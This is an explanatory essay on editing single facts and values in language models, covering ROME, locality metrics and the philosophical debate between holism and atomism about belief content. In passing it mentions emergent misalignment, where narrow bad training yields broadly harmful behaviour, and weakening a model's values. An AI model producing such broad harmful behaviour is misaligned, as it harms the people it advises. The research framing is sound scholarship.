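# Can a Language Model's Beliefs and Values Be Edited One at a Time?

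## What it means to edit a belief or a value

Model editing is the practice of changing one thing in the output of a finished language model, such as a single wrong fact, while leaving everything else alone and without training the model again from the start. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a large body of text, which goes out of date and contains errors, biases and private details that the model picks up. Interest in editing these faults grew quickly, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) counted at least 17 papers on model editing in 2023 alone. Researchers also try to shift values, such as how much weight a model's advice gives to animal welfare. It is an open question whether any such change can be confined to its target. Part of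 the question is engineering, and part is an old dispute in philosophy over whether a belief has its content by itself or only together with other beliefs.

### What an edit changes

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Even a small model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, from its weights and a particular input to produce an output. An intervention can change the weights or activations directly, or change only the input text.

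| Method | What it changes | Example: moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | A few of the stored numbers, by direct calculation | Rewrite one matrix so that the tower's name brings up Rome |
| Finetuning | Many or all of the weights, by further training | Train on sentences that place the tower in Rome |
| Steering | The activations, while the model runs | Add a direction that stands for Rome to the internal activity |
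| Prompting | The input text | Begin the prompt with the claim that the tower is in Rome |

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares finetuning, steering and prompting by what they do to the model. Finetuning is hard to reverse and can erode abilities unrelated to the training examples. Steering and prompting stop working as soon as someone removes the added direction or text. Prompting is therefore not strictly an edit to the model, but it is a useful baseline because it shows what a model can do with a claim with its weights unchanged.

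### The standard edit and its three tests

Research on factual edits has settled on one format. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, and the edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object:

$$(s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*)$$

In the best-known example, *s* is the Eiffel Tower, *r* is "is located in the city of", *o* is Paris and *o\** is Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits a single weight matrix, and the project page illustrates the method with this example. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) still uses the same edit. The new fact is deliberately false. It is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data, so if the model outputs Rome, the edit is almost certainly the cause.

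Hase and colleagues point out that, in practice, the procedure by itself only changes the output for one prompt from an unwanted answer to a wanted one. Three tests check whether an edit has done more than this. In these tests, *f* is the model before editing and *f′* is the model afterwards. Each edit *i* in a test set of *N* has an edited prompt *x*, a paraphrase *p* of it, an unrelated prompt *u* and the new object *o\**. The bracket **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false.

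$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f'(x_i) = o_i^*\right]$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f'(p_i) = o_i^*\right]$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f'(u_i) = f(u_i)\right]$$

For the tower, *x* might be "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", *p* "The city where tourists find the Eiffel Tower is", and *u* "The Louvre is located in the city of". Some papers use "efficacy" for reliability and "specificity" for locality, and the details also vary. For instance, *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) gives partial credit for partly correct answers. The scheme has hardly changed, and *ROSE* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as text.

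Locality tests compare the edited model's output with its output before the edit, not with the correct answer. A model that placed the Louvre in Lyon before the edit and still does so afterwards therefore passes.

The score also depends heavily on which unrelated prompts the testers choose, because damage is concentrated near the target and prompts about distant subjects miss it. Meng and colleagues finetuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and tested it on two benchmarks. On zsRE, whose unrelated questions cover a wide range of subjects, accuracy on those questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. Their own benchmark, CounterFact, uses prompts about neighbours, meaning subjects that share the old object, as the Louvre shares Paris with the Eiffel Tower. The share of these prompts on which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

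With newer editing methods, gains on one of the three scores still come with losses on another. *KLOD* (2026) reports 99.9% reliability, 87.9% generalisation and 78.5% locality on zsRE after 3,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Two rival finetuning methods in the same comparison kept reliability and generalisation high, but their locality collapsed on CounterFact.

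### Three senses of "local"

An edit can be local in three senses. It can change few weights. It can change few behaviours, which is what the locality test measures. Or it can change how the model treats a single claim, while changing its other outputs only as far as that claim requires. People easily confuse these senses, but an edit that is local in one sense may not be local in another.

An edit that changes few weights can still change many other answers. When Meng and colleagues finetuned a single layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the model preferred the new answer on every edited prompt. But the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which it preferred the true answer fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. In the example, the model would favour Rome over Paris as the location of the tower and of most other Paris landmarks.

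Steering has an even greater mismatch between the size of an edit and the range of its effects. By the formulas in *Why Steering Works* (2026), a full weight update to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs can adjust nearly 17 million numbers, while a steering vector has only 4,096. But the vector adds the same quantity to the activations whatever the prompt is about, so a push towards Rome would also affect questions about the Louvre or lunch.

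An edit can change a few of a model's behaviours without changing the content of its beliefs. GRACE, one of the editors that Fang and colleagues use for comparison, freezes the model's original weights and adds a lookup table. When the activations at one layer are close enough to a stored entry, GRACE replaces them. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, it scored 0.99 on reliability, 1.00 on locality and 0.05 on generalisation. A model edited this way would say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when asked in one form of words, but would still say Paris for nearly every other phrasing. A small change in behaviour can also involve every weight in the model. Finetuning could in principle shift them all slightly while a penalty in the training objective kept every answer but one the same.

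ROME, which alters one matrix, does well on both counts. On GPT-J it scored 99.9% on the edited prompts, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbours. According to the project page, the edited model also gives directions from Berlin as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Even so, it is hard to say exactly what the edit changed. *But is it really in Rome*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tested the edit with prompts that leave out the tower's name. When prompted about Rome, the edited model continued with the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still placed the Eiffel Tower there. These tests were informal and mostly used GPT-2, but Meng and colleagues accept the underlying point. They write that ROME's edits run in one direction, so a sentence about a landmark and the same sentence reversed need two separate edits.

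An edit can also change a single belief while changing many weights and behaviours. Suppose that finetuning on thousands of documents, which moves weights throughout the network, led a model to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. The model would then place it in Italy, send visitors to a different airport and leave it off lists of things to see in Paris. It would still quote the ticket price in euros, since France and Italy share a currency. Most of these behaviours are new, but they all follow from the one changed belief. Minimising the number of changed answers is therefore the wrong goal for an editor.

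Even a small edit can also change a model's internal activity across several topics. Friedman and Song applied the tower edit to Gemma-2-2B and compared its internal features, patterns of activity that respond to recognisable topics, before and after. Features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy switched on, while features for the French Revolution and French port cities switched off. These may simply be the topics that accompany the word "Rome", since the comparison used the edited prompt itself, where the model is now about to output that word. The comparison does not show that the edit changed anything the model would output about Roman history.

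### Warranted changes and side effects

Suppose an edit makes a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the model then says the tower is in Italy, that change is warranted, because a rational believer who accepted the edit would make it too. Placing the Louvre in Rome as well would be a side effect, because the edit gives no reason for it. Counting how many answers changed does not distinguish warranted changes from side effects.

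Papers use "ripple effects" for both the changes an edit warrants and its unwanted side effects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced the term for warranted changes, the facts a model needs to add, alter or delete to fit the edit. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) keeps that sense and adds a category of "over-ripple errors". But *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) defines the ripple effect as a side effect that editors should aim to eliminate completely. Taken literally, that aim would also rule out warranted changes, such as updating the Eiffel Tower's country to Italy after an edit moves it to Rome.

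*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov et al., 2025) also uses "ripple effect" for side effects, meaning any unintended change in related knowledge. For example, removing virology knowledge from a model can worsen its answers about allergies. The paper plots the loss of accuracy against distance in meaning from the target to show how far the damage spreads, which a single locality score hides. But distance doesn't show whether a change is warranted. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location should change the model's answer about the best airport for visiting it, but not its answer about where the Louvre is, even though the two landmarks are closely related in topic.

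The same difficulty applies to the locality test. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) splits locality into two parts, one of which requires that answers about the edited entity's other features stay the same. The tower's height and builder should stay the same, but its country should change, even though "country" is a different feature from "city". Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for stability only on relations that the edited object does not influence. Someone has to identify those relations before running the test, and for many edits they are far from obvious.

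### Beliefs, values and goals without minds

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. One way to avoid this is to define the words by behaviour. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems that people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief when its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that interpretivists in the philosophy of mind offer the same definition as a theory of belief itself, whereas Chalmers only stipulates it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that observers can apply interpretationist conditions for belief and desire without knowing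 a system's inner structure.

Working definitions are enough for studying edits. A model believes a claim to the extent that its outputs, across wordings and tasks, are what we would expect if it treated the claim as true. It has a value to the extent that it consistently favours some outcomes or considerations over others in what it recommends, refuses or does. It has a goal to the extent that its behaviour promotes some outcome as circumstances change, taking another route if the first one fails. All three come in degrees. For example, a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when a prompt names the tower, but in Paris when a prompt refers to it without naming it, only partly holds either belief.

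These definitions are hard to apply in some cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that it is easy to catch a model contradicting itself but hard to know which statement it believes, because a model that only converses takes no other actions that could show this. Hase and colleagues raise the possibility that a model is more like a simulator of many agents, or a database, than a single agent. If it is a simulator, an edit may change one simulated agent but not the others, and a failure to generalise might then have little to do with the editing method.

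Values are harder to specify than facts because they do not fit the triple. Congdon's example of a quasi-belief is the view of Claude, Anthropic's model, that animal welfare is important. Someone who wanted to weaken that commitment would have no single object to replace. Different advice about farming would be a warranted change and careless medical advice would be a side effect, but reasonable people would disagree about many cases in between. The side effects can also be large, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

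The question about a belief is whether an edit can make the warranted changes without side effects. Before asking this about a goal, we need to know whether the goal is separate enough from the model's other goals to be corrected on its own.

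## Holism and atomism about what a belief means

Whether an edit can change one belief and leave the rest alone depends partly on what gives a belief its content. A belief's content is what it represents as true, so the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris differs in content from the belief that it is in Rome. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief could keep its content if the believer's other beliefs were different.

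### Three views of content

Atomists hold that a belief's content does not depend on its relations to other beliefs. Molecularists hold that it depends on a small set of related beliefs, which people can share even if they disagree about much else. Holists hold that it depends on the belief's place in a whole theory, or even in everything the person believes. Block (1998) makes these distinctions in *Holism* and treats the meaning of sentences and the content of beliefs as two aspects of one question, so examples about words also apply to beliefs.

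The three views differ on what someone needs to think about the Eiffel Tower. For an atomist, the right causal connection to the tower could be enough. A molecularist might also require a few beliefs, such as that the tower is a physical structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* gives a similar example, in which the meaning of "kill" might depend on the meanings of "cause" and "die". For a holist, the person's beliefs about Paris, iron, tourists and much else all help determine the thought's content. Strict holism implies that changing the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the others.

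### The argument for holism

Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of atomism, thought that every argument for holism had the same basic shape, which Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, sets out. In terms of inferential links, meaning a person's dispositions to move from one belief to another, it runs:

1. Some of a belief's inferential links help to fix its content.
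2. If some of them do, all of them do.
3. So all of a belief's inferential links help to fix its content.

The conclusion applies widely because the links form chains. In the Stanford entry's example, "squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". Such chains connect every word to every other, and a change to one word spreads to the rest.

The case for counting inferential links as part of meaning is that reference alone seems too coarse to capture what people think. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. If the content of a desire were just the people and things it concerns, Oedipus would have wanted and not wanted the same thing. The two desires differ once their inferential links count, since Oedipus drew different conclusions about "Jocasta" and "my mother". Scientific terms give a similar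 reason. Block points out that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, along with methods for solving problems, rather than one at a time from definitions in familiar words.

Atomists deny that any inferential link fixes content. *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (Dennett, 1988) describes Fodor's theory, in which a symbol in the head stands for a property because of a causal link between the two. Roughly, a mental symbol means *cat* if cats cause it, and if other things cause it only because cats do. If a small dog at dusk triggers the symbol, that is a mistake, because the dog would not trigger it unless cats did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no theory of this kind has convincingly separated mistakes from correct uses. Words such as "of" and "unless" are also a difficulty, because in isolation they have nothing in the world to be causally linked to.

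Molecularists hold that some links fix content and others don't, so they have to say which ones do. An obvious answer is that only analytic links do. Analytic statements are true purely because of what they mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), while the truth of synthetic statements also depends on how the world is ("bachelors dislike commitment"). But W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that this distinction has no principled basis, and many philosophers agreed. Without it, molecularists need another way to identify the links that fix content, and their proposals remain controversial.

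Even if Quine was right, it does not follow that every link fixes content. Block compares this inference to concluding that everyone is bald because no principled number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. His reply is good if the analytic–synthetic distinction is only vague. But Fodor and Lepore make a stronger claim in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, that no expressions are true or false solely because of their meaning. If so, although there are clear cases of bald men, the molecularist has no clear cases of analytic truth to start from.

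The stronger complaint also threatens holism. If a link can fix content only by being analytic, and no link is analytic, then no link fixes content, which is what atomists believe. Block avoids this conclusion by denying that a link must be analytic to fix content. So Quine's attack challenges molecularism without showing whether holism or atomism should replace it.

Strict holism also needs an assumption that the three steps leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strict holists must assume that every change in what determines a meaning changes the meaning. Without this assumption, a change in one belief could leave the contents of the others the same, even if every belief contributes to the content of every other. Similarly, every ballot counts towards an election, but one switched vote rarely changes the winner.

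### Holism about evidence

Quine is also the source of a holism about evidence, which people easily confuse with holism about content. An experiment tests a statement only together with assumptions about the equipment, the background theory and the mathematics, so when a prediction fails, scientists may give up the statement or any of the assumptions. As a result, almost any belief can turn out to bear on any other. In an example from McClamrock's *Holism Without Tears* (1989), finding out which brand of coffee you are drinking could affect how you vote. If everyone decent is boycotting that brand and a friend bought it, you might stop trusting the friend's political advice.

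Holism about evidence is a claim about which beliefs give reasons for which others. It doesn't settle whether the beliefs would have had different contents without those connections. Holism about content is odder, because it implies that learning your aunt had polio as a girl slightly changes what you mean by "polio". Block explains that deriving it from holism about evidence requires the logical positivists' doctrine that a statement's meaning is the method of confirming it. Anyone who rejects that doctrine can accept Quine's point about evidence and still be an atomist. McClamrock, who rejects holism about meaning, says it is easy to slide into it from holism about evidence, but that nobody has to.

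So the fact that an edit leads to other warranted changes is not in itself evidence for holism about content. A model that accepts that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has reason to change its travel advice, and an atomist would expect a rational believer to do the same.

### The surgeon and the brother in Cleveland

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues for holism with a story about brain surgery, told in Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*. Suppose that beliefs are sentences written in the brain, and that a skilled neurosurgeon adds the false belief that the patient has an older brother in Cleveland. When the patient wakes up, somebody asks about siblings. If the operation has gone well, the patient mentions the brother. Somebody then asks the brother's name.

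Dennett thinks one of two things would happen. The patient might start making things up, as people with the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome sometimes do, and say that the brother is named Alfonso, drives a taxi, and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. In that case the surgeon has put in something that generates many beliefs. Or the patient might be startled by the answer, remember being an only child, and take it back. Then, Dennett concludes, the surgeon never wired in a belief at all, because it disappeared as soon as the patient thought about it. A patient who kept saying "I'm an only child and I have an older brother living in Cleveland" would just be parroting a sentence. In all of these cases, the surgeon has failed to install that one belief alone.

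An atomist can accept this story and still reject holism. The patient takes the answer back because it contradicts the memory of being an only child, and two beliefs can contradict each other only if each has a content. So perhaps the surgeon did install the belief, and the patient's other beliefs then led the patient to give it up. If the patient invents Alfonso instead, the new belief has caused others, but that does not make them part of its content. Fodor went much further. According to Dennett's review, he accepted that the thought that three is a prime number could be someone's entire mental life, and Block reports his view that there could be minds with only one belief.

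The atomist has the stronger argument here, because the patient had the concepts of a brother and of Cleveland before the operation. On an atomist theory, those concepts already had their meanings, and the surgeon only had to combine them. A case in which the patient lacked the concepts too would be harder for the atomist to answer.

### Mrs. T

The philosopher Stephen Stich describes such a case in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. Mrs. T was a real person who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she often described the assassination and explained its political effects. In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot recent events first, then the difference between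 the Senate and the House, and eventually what a president does and who George Washington was.

A few weeks before Mrs. T died, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said he had been assassinated. But she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether an assassinated person dies. She had forgotten what dying was, and could not tell Stich whether she herself had died. When he asked again whether she remembered what had happened to McKinley, she said yes, he was assassinated.

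Stich reconstructs the conversation from memory and simplifies Mrs. T's illness by supposing that it only erased memories. He then asks whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. Nearly everyone he asked said no. Stich concludes that whether we credit someone with a belief depends on which related beliefs they hold.

Stich is arguing against a theory on which a belief is a stored sentence, and which belief it is depends on how it would interact with other sentences if they were present. Defenders of this theory can reply that the illness removed thousands of sentences and left this one untouched. If someone restored the others, Mrs. T would again infer that McKinley was dead. On their view, she therefore has the same belief as before but has lost the means to do anything with it. Fodor similarly held that a young child who recognises his father and uses the word "father" might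 have the adult concept, even though he shows no sign of having the concepts *male* or *parent*. An atomist can add that the near-unanimous "no" is weaker evidence than it seems, since Stich himself warns that people's judgments about what someone believes shift with the framing of the question.

This reply is harder to defend than the one about the surgeon. If causal links to the world give a concept its content, Mrs. T's concept of assassination needs such a link, and by the end she could not have recognised an assassination if she had seen one. Her knowledge of killing and death used to connect the word with those events. *Dispositions Indisposed* (2000) makes a general objection of this sort to Fodor. His theory relies on what would cause a person to use a mental symbol, and that depends on the person's other mental states. An atomist could appeal to the word's history in Mrs. T's life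 instead of her present dispositions, but then a belief could keep its content after losing every use it ever had.

In less extreme examples, the answer is a matter of degree. Stich gives the example of his eight-year-old son, who says that E = mc². The boy has a belief of some kind, but Stich thinks it is very different from the one the boy would express with the same words after studying science for ten more years. In another example, future scientists agree that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen, but their theory of hydrogen is radically unlike ours. Most people who have not studied philosophy feel pulled towards both yes and no when asked whether these scientists share our belief.

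### The instability objection

If the content of a belief depends on everything a person believes, every change of mind seems to change that content. Block illustrates this with the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon". Someone who accepts the sentence and later rejects it will draw different inferences from it. On strict holism, the sentence's meaning has therefore changed, so the person is rejecting a different claim from the one they used to accept. If so, nobody can consider a single proposition they believe, find it false and give it up.

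Fodor and Lepore describe this as the bottom of a slippery slope that begins with the idea that inferences fix meaning. It would also follow that no two people ever share a belief, that translation is impossible, and that nobody can contradict anybody else. A psychological generalisation such as "people who believe they are in immediate danger release adrenaline" would apply to hardly anyone, because no two people's beliefs about danger are connected to exactly the same other beliefs.

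It is unclear whether any holist is committed to all this. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, call Fodor's version of holism a straw man and say they can think of no one who has explicitly endorsed it. They defend a graded holism, in which two beliefs differ in content only if the beliefs around them differ substantially. They compare having a belief to belonging to a species. The ancestors of today's echidnas become less echidna-like the further back one goes, and there is no well-motivated point at which they stop being echidnas, but biologists can still make useful generalisations about echidnas.

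The usual reply to the instability objection relies on graded holism. Someone who changes their mind about Bernini no longer means exactly what they meant before, but they mean something similar enough to allow for disagreement, communication and changes of mind. Pessin (*In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, 1995) likewise grants that holists face the problems in principle but argues that they can avoid them in practice.

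The weak point is the notion of similarity. If we say that two people mean nearly the same thing by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, we assume that they mean the same thing by "mammal" and "pet". A strict holist cannot assume that, because similarity of meaning was supposed to replace sameness of meaning. Block, who defends the reply, concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are similar. Two people may also have very few shared beliefs to appeal to, as when one grew up in Omaha and the other has never visited it.

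Some holists try to avoid this circularity by dividing meaning into reference, which could work as atomists suppose, and a word's role in a person's thinking. Two people's "cat" beliefs are then similar if most of them are true under the same conditions, whatever roles the words play for each person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore object that nothing in this account ties a word's role to its reference. They ask why a word could not play the role of "water" in someone's thinking and yet refer to the number four.

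### Measuring instability in small language models

Language models let researchers measure similarity of meaning without first deciding which beliefs two people share. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, built small models to see how much word meanings change when the training text grows. Their models are holistic by construction because they represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which other words appear near it.

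In the simplest kind of model, each number in the list counts how often another word appears nearby. The paper's toy example uses the neighbours "paws", "bark" and "wing". The counts are (50, 77, 3) for "dog", (48, 4, 2) for "cat" and (0, 10, 47) for "bird". A standard measure of how alike two vectors **u** and **v** are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

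With vectors of counts, this is 1 for words with the same pattern of neighbours and 0 for words with no neighbours in common. Here it is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

A word can move in such a space in two ways. Absolute instability is a change in the word's own position, and differential instability is a change in its distances from other words. Rotating the whole space would move every word but leave every distance the same. Grindrod and colleagues argue that only differential instability matters for communication, since a word's meaning in these models lies in its relations to other words, not its coordinates. A practical test is to compare a word's nearest neighbours before and after a change.

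Their first model used Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which made the text 0.3% longer. "Know" appears 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. Adding the story slightly changed the similarity of "know" to each of its nine nearest neighbours (for "understand", from 0.95231 to 0.95284), but the nine words and their order stayed the same. "Glass" appears twice in the novel and five times in the story, which takes place in a café. All nine of its nearest neighbours changed, from words such as "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to words such as "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

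In a second, much larger test, Grindrod and colleagues trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors by predicting missing words, on about 143 million words of Wikipedia. They trained another copy on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 15% more text. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" were the same in both, except that the last two swapped places. "Atomism", which appears nine times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the encyclopedia, changed more but kept seven of its ten neighbours. Some of that change may be noise, because Word2vec starts from random numbers and gives different results each time it runs on the same text.

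These results answer the instability objection in its most general form. In both models the meaning of each word depends on its relations to others, yet adding text hardly moved common words relative to one another. The large changes affected words that had been rare. The comparison also avoids the circularity in the similarity reply, because it matches neighbours across models by spelling, without assuming that they mean the same. A critic can still ask how similar two meanings have to be for people to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues reply that communication may succeed by degrees, or that we can discover the threshold by observing when people complain of misunderstanding.

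The evidence bears less directly on beliefs. Both tests added text to a model's training material, whereas an edit replaces one claim with a contrary one. Word2vec also gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Neither model gives advice or answers questions, so neither has beliefs even in the behavioural sense that applies to a chatbot. Grindrod and colleagues also leave aside whether patterns of word use constitute meaning or only reflect it.

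### What each view predicts for an edited model

Suppose an edited model outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still lists it among the sights of France. Atomism, strict holism and graded holism describe this model differently.

| View | Can an edit change one belief alone? | The model that says "Rome" and "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict holism | No, by definition | All its beliefs have new contents |
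| Graded holism | Nearly, if the surrounding beliefs stay similar | It holds the new belief only in part |
| Molecularism | Yes, if the edit spares the few beliefs that fix content | It holds the belief, unless the tower's country is one of those few |
| Atomism | Yes | It may hold the belief fully and fail to reason from it |

Strict holism conflicts with the standard format for an edit, which keeps the subject and relation and replaces only the object. For a strict holist, the edit also changes, at least slightly, what "the Eiffel Tower" and "is located in" mean. No experiment could refute this, because even if the model answered every unrelated question as it did before, a strict holist would still say that its answers now express different beliefs. Strict holism therefore gives an engineer no reason to prefer one editing method to another.

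Atomism is also hard to test with behaviour alone. If a model fails to draw an expected inference from a belief, an atomist can say that the model has the belief but reasons poorly. Side effects wouldn't refute atomism either, because two beliefs could have independent contents and still share stored numbers, so that changing one damages the other. The question of propositional modularity is whether beliefs are separate in their causes and effects as well as in their contents, and answering it requires evidence about how the network works.

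Graded holism has consequences that experiments can test. If an edit makes a model produce the new sentence and nothing else, it has not created much of a belief. The lookup-table editor GRACE came close to this, since its edits rarely carried over to paraphrases. An edit that disturbs many neighbouring beliefs can also change what the target belief means, because its content depends on them. If beliefs behave like the words in Grindrod and colleagues' models, edits about obscure subjects should disturb neighbouring beliefs more than edits about familiar ones.

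On this view, locality comes in degrees, and existing tests measure part of it. On GPT-J, for example, ROME and single-layer finetuning were almost equally good at producing the new answer, but ROME left far more of the surrounding beliefs unchanged.

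## Where a network keeps a fact and what a weight edit touches

If a network stored each belief in its own place, an editor could change one without affecting the rest. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks don't store beliefs separately. They were writing about models of human memory, but their argument applies to any network that spreads its information over many weights, and researchers can now test parts of it on language models.

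### Propositional modularity and two small networks

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions. They call this propositional modularity. On this view, Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. He must know what cars, keys and refrigerators are to have this belief, but once he does, he can gain or lose it without changing his other beliefs.

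Even on the common-sense view, someone who loses a single belief also loses the beliefs that follow most immediately from it, as Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. For example, someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also stops believing that they unplugged something.

Propositional modularity also implies that a person can use one belief to reach a conclusion without using another that would also support it. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief is enough to conclude that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau used the first belief, the second, or both.

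Ramsey and colleagues built a network for which such questions seem to have no answer. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encoded a proposition's subject in ones and zeros, and the other eight encoded its predicate. They trained the network on 16 propositions until its output was above 0.9 for every true one, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for every false one, such as "Fish have legs". It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

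No part of Network A stands for the proposition that dogs have fur. Many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights, and the researchers could not identify any of the differences as the new proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives of them, but they left open whether it does.

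Network B was trained separately, not made by editing Network A. Two training runs that start from different random weights can end with very different weights even when the training propositions are identical. We therefore can't infer from the widespread differences between the networks how much of Network A would have to change to add one proposition.

Critics also objected that separate states might exist at a level above the weights. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that the raw memory looks meaningless. Someone who understood the system could still delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought the critics had to show that such a code was likely.

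Some critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activity that a proposition produces in the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A had the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a pattern of activity exists only while the network is processing that input. A disposition to produce the pattern would last long enough, but all of Network A's dispositions come from the same weights. Ramsey and colleagues therefore saw no way to say that one disposition was having an effect and another was not.

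### A layer as a memory of keys and values

Researchers studying larger networks have since found a candidate for the hidden code. Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector for each token through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part turns the token's vector into a longer vector, called the key. It multiplies the key by a matrix *W* to get a vector called the value, which it adds to the token's vector.

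Meng and colleagues proposed that *W* works as a memory. At the last token of a name such as "the Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the subject, and the value supplies facts about it. One matrix can hold many such pairs at once. Here is a matrix that holds two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the Eiffel Tower has the key (0.6, 0.8) and Mount Everest has the key (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying *W* by the tower's key gives the value (1, 2), and multiplying it by Everest's key gives (3, 1). Both pairs contribute to every number in *W*. The 3 in the top left, for instance, is the sum of 0.6 from the tower and 2.4 from Everest. The memory still returns both values exactly because the two keys are at right angles and so don't interfere.

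In this picture, a fact is a pattern across the whole matrix. Earlier work had linked facts to individual neurons, but Meng and colleagues describe them on their project page as "rank-one slices of parameter space". A rank-one matrix is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row.

### ROME step by step

ROME changes *W* in one layer. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it goes through three steps:

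1. **Find the key.** The editor runs the model on the tower's name after each of about 50 short random texts, records the key at the last token of the name, and averages the results to get *k\**.
2. **Find the new value.** The editor searches for a vector *v\** that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
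3. **Rewrite the matrix.** The editor adds a rank-one matrix to *W*, so that *k\** now produces *v\**.

The third step uses the formula

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Here *v\** − *Wk\** is the intended shift from the value the layer gives now to the value the editor wants. The matrix *C* records which directions keys usually take. It equals *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. If we multiply *W′* by *k\**, the product of the row vector and *k\** cancels the denominator, leaving *Wk\** + (*v\** − *Wk\**), which is *v\**.

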